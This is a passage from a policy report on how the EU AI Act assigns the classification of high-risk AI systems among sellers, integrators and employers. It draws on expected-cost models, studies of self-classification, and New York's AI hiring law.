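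The amendment that moved the Annex III duties to December 2027 also postponed those for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The legislators blamed the missing authorities and the lack of technical standards, which help companies show that they comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Until the others follow, companies will struggle to estimate the cost of a high-risk rating.

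The later date lets more existing products avoid the duties. The Act applies to a high-risk system on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, the date the first unit is sold applies to all later units of the same type and model. If the software company sells its assistant to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others without taking on the high-risk duties. A system intended for public authorities has to comply by August 2030 even if its design stays the same.

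A company that uses this rule must make a different classification by deciding whether each update is a significant change. Replacing the language model inside the assistant could alter every applicant's score while the screens look the same. The company has an obvious reason to call that a routine update, and it does not have to register the decision.

### What the register does to the chance of detection

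In the threshold model, the register matters because it affects the chance of detection. Suppose companies sell 2,000 AI products to employers, and an authority can examine 40 of them a year and always spots a wrong rating in those it examines. If it chooses products at random, each has a 2% chance of being examined that year. If compliance costs €30,000 and a company loses €1 million when caught, as assumed earlier, that chance is too low to deter companies from wrongly giving their products a low rating.

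Now suppose that 200 of the 2,000 products are registered as exempt, and the authority examines only those. Each then has a 20% chance of being examined, so the expected penalty for a wrong exemption rises from €20,000 to €200,000. A company choosing between the exemption and a high rating now chooses the high rating if it thinks the product has more than a 15% chance of being high-risk.

But then the authority examines none of the other 1,800 products. If it instead splits its examinations equally between registered and unregistered products, a registered product has a 10% chance of being examined and an unregistered one about 1.1%. A company that knows its product is high-risk can comply for €30,000, claim the exemption at an expected cost of €100,000, or say that the product is not in Annex III, which leaves no entry in the register and has the lowest expected cost, about €11,000.

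Real authorities would do better than this because they can read advertisements and follow up complaints. A company that openly sells a CV ranker would find it hard to argue that its product has nothing to do with recruitment, and making such an implausible claim would be some evidence that it intended to avoid the rules. Leaving a product unregistered is safer when its description is vaguer, such as a "workplace productivity assistant" that also scores staff.

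Article 80 affects the size of the penalty. Suppose a company can pass off a wrong exemption as an honest mistake, in which case the authority only makes it comply. At a 20% detection rate, waiting for the authority costs €6,000 on average, while complying from the start costs €30,000. If the authority can prove deliberate avoidance in a quarter of the cases it detects, and the company then loses €1 million on top of the compliance cost, waiting costs €56,000 on average and complying from the start is cheaper again.

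The written assessment is useful here because it commits the company to its reasons before the first sale. If those reasons contradict its marketing or internal emails, the authority can use the contradiction as evidence. A company that assessed its product carefully but got it wrong can use the same document in its defence.

For small companies, the limit on fines may matter more than the quality of the evidence. At a 20% detection rate, the start-up that risks a fine of at most €60,000 faces an expected fine of no more than €12,000. Even if it also had to pay for compliance once caught, waiting would cost it at most €18,000 on average, less than the €30,000 cost of complying from the start. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a medium-sized business. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum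 fine for breaching the high-risk duties fell from €15 million to €3 million.

These calculations assume that the company has considered Annex III. A small firm that sells shift-planning software might add a feature that scores employees' reliability without knowing that the Act covers the evaluation of workers. It would have no assessment for an authority to request, and its product would not be on the register. Article 80 does not obviously apply, because it concerns systems that their providers have exempted under Article 6(3). An authority would have to use its general market surveillance powers, and would first have to learn that the feature exists.

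## Who classifies when a system has no fixed purpose, or its purpose changes?

The AI Act treats ranking job applicants as high-risk, even when an employer does it with an ordinary chatbot whose seller may never have mentioned recruitment. Under the Act, sellers rate their own products by intended purpose. That works for the screening assistant, because the software company has one purpose in mind and has to name it to attract buyers. But a chatbot's seller promises help with almost anything, so there is no single purpose to rate.

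If a promise like that covers every task the chatbot can do, the chatbot is high-risk, and its seller must meet the high-risk requirements even for restaurants that only want it for a menu. If it covers only the tasks the seller names, the seller can avoid the requirements by never naming a sensitive one. Either way, a single rating for the product will be wrong for some of its customers.

The law therefore needs a rule for interpreting a vague purpose, or a rule that moves responsibility for classification to whoever makes the purpose specific. The EU now has a version of each, but they fit together badly.

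### The Council's good-faith exemption

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose systems. The Council added some in December 2022. Under its text, a general-purpose system that could be used as a high-risk system, or as part of one, had to meet the high-risk requirements in a form that the Commission would adapt later. A provider was exempt if it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other accompanying information.

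The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to stop it. These conditions made it very uncertain which providers would qualify for the exemption. Any company that sells a chatbot to businesses must suspect that some recruiter will paste in CVs, so a strict authority could have refused the exemption to every popular chatbot, while a lenient one could have granted it to any company whose manual stated the exclusion.

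In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published a policy brief signed by more than 50 experts and organisations. The signatories argued that developers should not be able to use a standard legal disclaimer to avoid responsibility, because the burden would then fall on companies further down the chain that lack the resources and access to deal with the risks. They also wanted the law to cover the development stage, when developers make choices that their customers cannot undo.

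The final Act dropped the exemption and instead gave makers of general-purpose models some duties that apply whatever their customers do, including providing documentation to companies that build systems on their models. But Article 25 still contains the exclusion clause, which affects how much help the original seller must give to someone who turns its product into a high-risk system.

### When a broad purpose includes a high-risk one

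The European Commission adopts something close to the broad reading in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines. An authority would look at everything the seller publishes or agrees about the system, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documents. If these present the system as useful for almost any task or setting, without consistent limits that exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where the system is capable of such uses and the seller could reasonably foresee them.

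A seller can't avoid a high-risk classification with a line in its terms of service if the rest of its presentation promotes high-risk uses. Suppose a chatbot company forbids use in recruitment on page 14 of its terms, but its website shows a manager using the chatbot to compare three job candidates. Under the draft, the chatbot is high-risk. The company would have a much better case if the manual, the contract and the sales material all stated the same limit and no example contradicted it.

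DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues instead that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose by choosing what to do with it, and may therefore take on the duties of the Act's provider. On this view, the employer is responsible for the ranking. The firm accepts that paragraph 12 complicates matters by effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It expects sellers to find this presumption hard to rebut, because many openly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

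DLA Piper's starting point is hard to reconcile with the definition in Article 3(12), which depends on what the *provider* intends and specifies. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot is not its provider. The firm's conclusion may still be right, but only because Article 25 can make the employer the provider under the Act, in which case the employer's intentions count.

Paragraph 12 is hard to reconcile with the same definition, because a company that has never mentioned recruitment has arguably not specified it as a use. The draft partly relies on what the seller could foresee instead. But the Act separately classifies foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the European Commission itself draws that distinction two paragraphs earlier.

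Sellers can also cite the 2026 amendment, in which the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose and, separately, systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Legislators could have written a similar foreseeability test for high-risk systems if they had wanted one.

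Paragraph 12 is more convincing when a company tells businesses that its chatbot can handle any office task than when the company's materials are merely vague. A company that makes that claim has at least specified office tasks, and choosing whom to interview is one.

### How an employer becomes the Act's provider

The other rule moves the responsibility. Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

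- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

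A separate rule covers regulated products such as machinery. If an AI safety component is sold with the product under the manufacturer's name, or the manufacturer later puts it into service under that name, the manufacturer is its provider under the Act.

A recruitment agency that buys the screening assistant and resells it under its own brand becomes the provider, even if it doesn't change the software. Modifications are harder to judge than rebranding. A modification is substantial if the original compliance assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose covered by that assessment.

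CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. These changes are likely to be substantial, so the retailer would become the provider.

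The answer is less clear if the retailer makes only one smaller change. It might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it every year on the latest twelve months of applications, or adjust the scoring weights through the seller's settings page. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist changes who gets an interview without changing any code. A change that the seller foresaw and assessed at the start is not a substantial modification, so a broader initial assessment costs the seller more but gives its customers more freedom to adapt the product.

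CERRE also points out that many small updates could together transform a system even if each one falls below the threshold. It suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on their cumulative effect, though this would add to the compliance burden.

### When does a chatbot's purpose change?

A general-purpose chatbot usually has no initial assessment to compare a change against. The easiest case is a company that builds a tool on top of one. In CERRE's example, the tool sends the chatbot a job description and a batch of CVs with a fixed prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has changed only the chatbot's purpose and not the underlying software.

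Suppose an employer buys the same chatbot as a general assistant for all its staff. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they ask it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically. CERRE considers it unclear whether that is enough to make the employer a provider. It has similar doubts about lecturers who use a chatbot to write exam questions and model answers but grade the students' work by hand. A low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

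The recruiter who pastes in CVs and asks for a ranking is more like the company with the fixed prompt. But Article 25 requires a change to the system's intended purpose, and she may only have used the system in a way its seller did not intend. If every unintended use changed the purpose, little would count as misuse under the Act. But if no such use changed it, an employer could rank thousands of applicants with a chatbot and remain the deployer of a low-risk system.

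A sensible rule would distinguish an isolated lapse from a settled practice. An employer that gives its recruiters a standard ranking prompt, or relies on chatbot rankings for every vacancy, has adopted a purpose of its own. One recruiter's one-off experiment looks more like misuse. Neither the Act nor the draft guidelines on classification make this distinction, but the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. CERRE wants them to cover cases where staff gradually bring a system into high-risk use through their everyday work, without anyone deciding that they should.

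The employer's role also depends on the seller's marketing, which the employer may never have seen. If the chatbot was already high-risk under paragraph 12, recruitment was already one of its purposes, so the employer has not changed anything and is still a deployer, with the relatively light duties in Article 26. If the seller consistently excluded high-risk uses, the same ranking makes the employer the provider. It would then have to manage the system's risks, govern its data, prepare technical documentation and show that the system is accurate and robust.

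The two companies might have to argue the point before different authorities. The AI Office generally supervises the seller if one corporate group makes both the model and the chatbot, and national authorities supervise deployers outside that group. Unless the authorities coordinated, the AI Office could accept the seller's exclusion of high-risk uses while a national authority decided that the seller had promoted them.

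### What the original seller owes

When another party becomes the provider of a specific system, the original seller stops being its provider but must cooperate closely with the new one. The 2024 text described this duty only in general terms. Since the 2026 amendment, the duty has expressly included, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing.

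All three would be useful to an employer that had become a provider, because it cannot inspect how the chatbot company trained the model. Without them, it might discover only by trial and error that the rankings change when it lists the same CVs in a different order. But the Act does not appear to require the employer to tell the chatbot company what it has done, according to CERRE, and a chatbot company with many customers may be unable to monitor every use. It may therefore not learn that it owes help until somebody asks.

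The seller does not have to provide this help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. According to CERRE, it is unclear where this statement must appear, what form it should take and whether the seller must back it up with technical safeguards.

Together with paragraph 12, this exception means the duty to cooperate would rarely apply to sellers of general-purpose chatbots. A seller that does not consistently exclude high-risk uses already has a high-risk system and must meet the full requirements itself. A seller that does exclude them has probably met the condition for refusing to help. The duty would mainly apply to products with a narrow purpose, such as a translation tool whose seller never considered that someone might turn it into a test for asylum seekers. It would also apply when someone substantially modifies a system that was high-risk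 from the start.

The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers can also help. The rule covers suppliers of models, tools and services as well as whole AI systems. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms.

The amendment added AI models to the list of things this rule covers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, had reported in March that the Parliament's negotiators wanted to extend cooperation duties to the makers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. A penalty matters because a supplier saves work by delaying or sending vague documents, while the company waiting for them bears the legal risk.

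Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that exclude high-risk uses. If an authority regards a chatbot as "used or integrated" in the employer's high-risk system, the chatbot company could therefore have to sign an agreement to assist its successor, even if it has no duty to cooperate with that successor. CERRE calls the relationship between the two rules unclear. For the screening assistant, the question is whether a foundation model provider can accept payment from the software company but rely on its own usage policy to refuse the agreement.

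Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk uses from this duty as well. But the exclusion should not protect a supplier that already has a contract concerning the high-risk system if its marketing or the circumstances show that it knew about and accepted the use. He would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract for that system. A cloud company between the software company and the foundation model provider would collect the necessary information from the model provider and pass it on.

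Under his proposal, the software company would not have to track down suppliers it has never dealt with, but the weakest contract in the chain would limit the help it gets. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the high-risk system's provider and its suppliers, so it does not clearly oblige the cloud company's suppliers to give the cloud company anything.

### Who gains from an exclusion clause?

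An exclusion clause can make the employer less willing to admit what it is doing. Suppose ranking applicants with the chatbot saves the employer €80,000. Complying with the high-risk requirements costs it €30,000 if the chatbot company provides documents and test access, and €100,000 if the employer has to find everything out for itself. If it uses the chatbot without complying, there is a 5% chance that an authority catches it and it loses €1 million.

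With help, the employer gains €50,000 by complying and an expected €30,000 by keeping quiet, so it complies. Without help, complying would leave it €20,000 worse off than not using the chatbot, while keeping quiet would still gain it an expected €30,000. An employer that cares only about money would then hide its use of the chatbot, and would have a reason not to ask the chatbot company questions, since a question might reveal that it was breaking the contract.

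The chatbot company also has a financial incentive to exclude high-risk uses. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 business customers want help with a high-risk use, and helping each one costs €10,000, or €200,000 in total. If the company excludes those uses and all 20 customers leave, it loses €100,000 a year at the earlier figure of €5,000 per customer. If only five take the exclusion clause seriously and leave, while the other 15 ignore it and carry on, the company loses €25,000 a year.

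Paragraph 12 makes this strategy more expensive, because the company must also remove recruitment from its advertising and may lose business as a result. But employers can discover that a chatbot compares CVs without seeing an advertisement, so a company with a well-known product could keep much of its revenue from high-risk uses even if it excludes them in every document it publishes.

There is still a good case for letting sellers exclude such uses. The employer chose to rank applicants, knows it is doing so and benefits from it. The chatbot company may have no practical way to find out, short of monitoring its customers. With a clear exclusion, careful employers also know to buy a product designed for recruitment, from a company that has accepted the high-risk duties and prepared the documents. Such companies could struggle to compete if general-purpose sellers had to support every improvised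 alternative to their products.

Cost is a weaker argument. Spread over 1,000 customers, €200,000 of help comes to €200 each, which most businesses could afford, though a small developer with 50 customers would find it harder. Schnurr is more concerned that high-risk duties could spread through the whole market for digital services, reaching suppliers that have nothing to do with recruitment or policing. That could happen if the law required every component supplier to help, which is a good reason to limit the duty to suppliers with a substantial influence on the result. This limit would not exempt the company behind a chatbot that ranks applicants.

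The case for exclusion is therefore strongest for a seller that actually turns away high-risk business. Schnurr's condition would cover a seller that knowingly accepts such business, and paragraph 12 one that advertises for it. Neither would do much about a seller that removes the advertisements and avoids learning what its customers are doing.

### Agents that choose their own steps

AI agents are harder to classify under these rules because a user may set a goal without specifying the actions needed to achieve it. CERRE (2025) observed that such systems do not fit neatly into the Act's categories of high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and that much of the risk depends on how people deploy them.

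Suppose an office manager tells an agent to clear an overflowing mailbox. The mailbox contains 80 job applications. The agent compares them with the advertisement, files 20 for a reply and drafts rejections for the other 60. The manager approves the rejections all at once. The agent has now screened job applicants, although the manager only wanted it to empty the mailbox.

If the seller advertises the agent for any office task and excludes nothing, paragraph 12 would make the seller responsible for rating it as high-risk. If the seller has properly excluded recruitment, responsibility could move to the employer, but only if giving the agent access to the mailbox changed its intended purpose. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from a decision to deploy them for it. If neither rule applies, no one has to classify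 the selection.

The European Commission's draft guidelines address a simpler problem, where a company could divide a high-risk task among several harmless-looking parts. One agent might extract qualifications from CVs, another might score them and a third might write the interview invitations. Under paragraph 75, an authority would assess the agents as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A separate function that does not feed into the decision, such as booking interview rooms, could still be exempt.

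This principle extends to agents that coordinate their actions, but only if the actions together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. It would stop the software company from avoiding the rules by splitting up its screening assistant, but the mailbox case would remain unsettled because nobody intended a selection.

Systems from different companies can also affect each other. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update that makes the risk scores more accurate could also make the alarms less reliable, because the second company tested its system on the old scores. The update might not be a substantial modification of the first system, and nobody has modified the second, so it is unclear whether any company would have to reassess the combination.

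More suppliers also mean more agreements. In one of Schnurr's examples, a financial adviser agent might combine separate agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk evaluation, each with its own model. He thinks an employer using a similar arrangement to analyse job applications could find it very difficult or even impossible to identify every supplier and sign a contract with each. The open-source exemption would not remove the problem, because free online services rarely have an open-source licence.

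Timing is also a problem because the Act requires the provider to assess a system's intended use before selling it or putting it into service, and an agent sold in January may have carried out thousands of unforeseen tasks by June. The employer could not reasonably write a legal assessment for each task, but it does decide what the agent can access. Before connecting the agent to a mailbox, it could check whether the mailbox contains job applications and whether the agent is allowed to reply to them. It could then either classify the use as high-risk or withhold access. To decide, it would need to know what the agent is likely to do with that access, which the seller is usually better placed to find out by testing.

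## How accurate and honest is self-classification of AI in practice?

A company that gives a high-risk product a low rating may have misunderstood the law, or may have understood it and wanted to avoid the cost of complying. Clearer guidance can correct a misunderstanding, but a company that wants to avoid the rules will respond only to inspections and penalties. An authority that finds a wrong rating often can't tell whether it was a mistake or deliberate.

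Researchers have studied misunderstandings of the AI Act by asking people to classify systems when their answers had no consequences. They can't yet observe anyone evading the Act's high-risk duties, because those duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The closest evidence of evasion comes from New York City, where employers in effect decide whether a law on hiring software covers them.

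### Engineers who classify their own systems

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. They classified AI systems with a web tool that asked whether the EU AI Act covered the system, whether the system involved a banned practice, and whether it met the criteria for high-risk status. They could open explanations of legal terms, examples, the text of the law and the contact details of an expert.

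The first 11 participants each classified a system from their own work while researchers watched over a shared screen. One system scanned live video from trains for fights, another highlighted clauses in contracts, and a third controlled heating and ventilation in buildings. The other 67 used the tool alone. The software logged their clicks, and they filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

Schnitzer and colleagues saw several participants misclassify a system, but they do not report how often this happened. Some participants struggled to tell whether their software was an "AI system". The term "safety component" also caused trouble because the AI Act defines it differently from the EU's machinery rules, so an engineer who knows the machinery definition can give a wrong answer without noticing. The 2026 amendment has since clarified part of what the term means.

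Several participants also misread the question about banned practices, considering how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for. This would tend to make the rating too high. Lack of legal knowledge can therefore make ratings too high or too low, whereas a wish to avoid compliance costs lowers them.

Of the 67 participants who worked alone, 21 said they found particular questions difficult. Nine of them named the question about product-safety law. To answer it, the user must know whether any of 20 EU laws requires an outside assessment of the product. Participants were more confident when their system had a clear purpose, and struggled when it had many functions or was still in development. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot would face the same difficulty.

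The participants most often opened the definitions and examples. Only six of the 67 clicked on the expert's contact details, although the questionnaire showed strong support for having an expert available. The legal text helped least. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the tool's support makes people more confident and their ratings more consistent, but every participant had the tool, so there was no unaided group for comparison. Confidence is also a poor measure of accuracy, since the engineer with the wrong definition of "safety component" might be very confident. *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar set of questions helped people without legal training classify systems faster and more accurately, but the study used a draft of the Act.

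The study is most informative about integrators, since many of the 11 observed participants were developing or managing the product they classified. They knew what the product did but still had trouble applying the law to it. A large company would normally have lawyers check the rating, so its official ratings are probably better than its engineers' own, but a start-up may have no lawyer to ask.

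### How many systems have a clear answer?

Even experts can't always tell which risk category a system belongs to. In March 2023 the German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in business, published *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. The study classified 106 business systems under the drafts of the Act then in circulation. It rated 18% of them high-risk and 42% low-risk, found one that might be banned, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

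The share of unclear cases varied by business function. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. It was unclear, for example, whether a company that looks for fraud because the law requires it is working "on behalf of" the police, and whether software that predicts machine failures is a safety component if it runs outside the machine.

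These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the final Act added the exemption in Article 6(3) and changed other criteria. appliedAI developed its method with partner companies and wanted legislators to make the rules more precise, so it had some reason to emphasise the doubtful cases. But its basic finding is believable, and Britain's online tool for classifying contractors also leaves some cases undecided.

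appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would tend to choose the high rating to be safe. The threshold model suggests that this depends on enforcement. With a compliance cost of €30,000 and a loss of €1 million if caught, a company that sees a 50% chance that its product is high-risk chooses the high rating only if the detection rate is above 6%.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit subsidiary of appliedAI, repeated the exercise under the final Act with 628 German start-ups in *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026). Five language models voted on each start-up's risk category, based on a description drawn from its website, and two human reviewers checked the result. The reviewers could not classify 69 start-ups (11%) and rated 25% of the other 559 high-risk. They did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, which may apply to some of those rated high-risk.

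The institute contrasts the 25% with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. But the institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any one of its products was, and the start-ups had about four uses each. If each use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of start-ups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. A start-up's products probably resemble each other, so the true share of high-risk uses is likely above 7%, but the study does not show that the Commission was wrong.

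The models' label matched the reviewers' final decision for 89.6% of the start-ups. That figure probably overstates the models' accuracy, because the reviewers saw the label before they decided and may have accepted some doubtful labels. The reviewers moved 55 start-ups out of the high-risk category and none into it, so the models seem to have been overcautious.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested automatic classification on written scenarios. The classifier found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it labelled high-risk were correct. Newer models may do better than those in either study. But the benchmark's prompt stated the AI system's intended use, and the German study relied on the start-ups' own websites. A company that wants a low rating can give a misleading description to a language model as easily as to an authority.

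### Why the criteria need judgement

Some of the doubt comes from the Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A company that claims the Article 6(3) exemption is claiming that its system poses no significant risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a company could interpret each part of the definition in several ways and choose the interpretation that suits it, which they call "risk hacking".

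The probability of harm depends on whether it is measured per use or over a longer period. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000. The chance of harm in a single use is 0.1%, but if 10,000 people apply in a year, the tool will almost certainly wrongly reject somebody. A company can also estimate probability from its own records. If it has recorded no harm, it may report a probability of zero, which gives it an incentive not to look for harm.

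Severity is hard to measure because the Act also protects fundamental rights, many of which have no price. Gasiola and colleagues note that an EU court awarded €400 to someone whose personal data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad, but nobody can put a similar figure on damage to democracy. They suggest ranking harms by seriousness instead of converting them all into euros.

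The two parts can then be combined in different ways. One is to calculate the expected risk by multiplying the probability *P* of each harmful event *E* by its severity *s* and adding up the results:

$$\text{Expected risk} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

By this measure, a tool with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €1 million of harm has an expected risk of €100, while a tool with a 90% chance of causing €200 of harm has one of €180, so the second looks riskier. A "severity-first" approach would set a minimum severity, say €100,000, and estimate probabilities only for harms above it. Of these two harms, it would assess only the €1 million one.

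Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies considering severity first, while also weighing the system's benefits and the costs of regulation. Annex III lists uses whose effects could be severe, and a low probability of harm matters only later, when a company claims the exemption. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, because no single one is right for every case.

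Their argument is theoretical, and they do not document any company that has done this. The four conditions in Article 6(3) and the rule on profiling also limit the opportunity to do so. But deciding whether a tool "materially influences" a decision still takes judgement, so a company that prefers a low rating can choose the most convenient reading and later describe it as an honest mistake.

### New York's hiring law

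New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other evidence. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give the score, so in practice the employer, as deployer, classifies its own use.

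A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to look for signs of compliance on the websites and job listings of 391 employers. The students searched as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for other parts of the job market.

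It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law, but the study can't show that. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why the students found nothing:

- the employer does not use such a tool;
- it uses one but has never heard of the law;
- it has decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- it accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor;
- it has an audit but keeps the results private to avoid legal trouble;
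- it notifies applicants by email or post;
- it has published the documents where few people would find them.

An employer that has decided the law does not cover its tool may be right, mistaken or dishonest, but its website looks the same in each case. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is complying.

The compliance rate is uncertain because the number of employers the law covered is unknown. If 10% of the 391 employers used covered tools, 39 should have published an audit, and the 18 that did give a compliance rate of 46%. If 60% used them, the rate is 8%.

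Of the 26 employers that replied to emails from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Employers that don't use the tools the law covers would say this, but so would employers that want to avoid an audit. One firm said it used the tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply, so the law did change some behaviour.

The published audits contain a stronger hint of selective disclosure. They report impact ratios, which compare how often different groups pass a stage of hiring. If 30% of women and 40% of men reach the interview, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid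 for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

Those employers had an obvious financial reason not to publish a bad result. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the published result would give the plaintiffs evidence. The pattern could also have innocent causes, such as employers dropping tools that failed, but it fits the auditors' accounts well.

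### What happened when someone checked

An authority with the power to demand documents could find out more than a student with a web browser, but New York's city government made little use of this opportunity, according to a December 2025 audit by the State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department responsible for the city's AI hiring law reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

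The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools, which could reveal how much weight recruiters give the scores.

These findings affect the threshold model because the chance of detection is the chance that an authority examines a product multiplied by the chance that it then notices the problem. The earlier EU register calculation assumed that the authority always noticed. If it noticed only one problem in 17, a 20% chance of examination would mean about a 1.2% chance of detection. The expected penalty would fall from €200,000 to about €12,000, well below the €30,000 cost of compliance. The comparison is rough because some of the 17 potential problems may not have been real violations.

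The city's reviews also missed the employers that matter most for classification, those that had wrongly decided they were exempt. These employers had published no audit for the department to review. The companies it examined had published one, so most had accepted that the law applied.

Wright and colleagues recommend that such a law should cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. The AI Act is closer to this because it starts from the system's intended purpose. Its register also lets outsiders see some of the decisions that remain hidden under New York's law. However, they would be as uncertain about an unregistered product as the students were about an employer that published nothing.

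### The missing experiment

None of this evidence shows whether a model provider, an integrator or a deployer would classify most accurately, because no study had different parties rate the same deployments. Schnitzer and colleagues studied employees of one company, the German researchers rated other people's products, and New York's law leaves the decision to employers. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) lists 641 systems and records who classified each batch, but a difference between two batches could come from the systems rather than the people who rated them.

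A better study would recruit about 400 real deployments, half of them high-risk. For each one, employees of the foundation model provider, the integrator and the deployer would separately rate the risk, using only the information their company normally has. A panel of lawyers would examine the product, the contracts and the deployer's actual use, then decide the correct rating without seeing the other three. A second panel would do the same for some of the deployments. If the two panels often disagreed, the researchers could not fairly count every rating that differed from the first panel's as an error.

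To separate ignorance from dishonesty, the researchers would randomly divide the deployments into two groups. In one group, the ratings would be confidential and have no consequences, so most errors would reflect a lack of knowledge. In the other, deployers would lose part of a payment if they chose a high rating, and more if a random check found that they had wrongly chosen a low one. If deployers gave low ratings to 10% of high-risk deployments in the confidential group and 25% in the paid group, the 15-point difference would measure the effect of the incentive. With 100 high-risk deployments in each group, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

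The foundation model provider would often not know that a deployment existed. The researchers should let it answer "don't know" and report how often it did, because forcing it to guess would hide its main weakness. They could then give it the integrator's product description and measure how much its ratings improved.

The experiment would probably make companies look more honest than they are. Firms with something to hide would be reluctant to take part, and a small payment is a much weaker incentive than a €30,000 compliance bill. Once the high-risk duties apply, a market surveillance authority could do better by inspecting a random sample of products, including unregistered ones. It could ask the integrator, its model supplier and a customer for their own ratings before announcing its decision. Random sampling is necessary because an authority that inspects only after complaints would mostly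 find errors that people can already see.

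## What happened when Britain moved a tax classification from contractors to their clients?

IR35, Britain's off-payroll working rules, covers contractors who work through their own companies, called personal service companies. Suppose a database specialist works full time in a retailer's office under its managers, but the retailer pays her company instead of putting her on its payroll. Without IR35, this arrangement would be taxed less than employing her directly. IR35 removes most of the difference if she works like an employee. Contractors call such work "inside IR35" and independent work "outside". An inside rating brings a larger tax bill, much as a high-risk rating under the AI Act brings more obligations.

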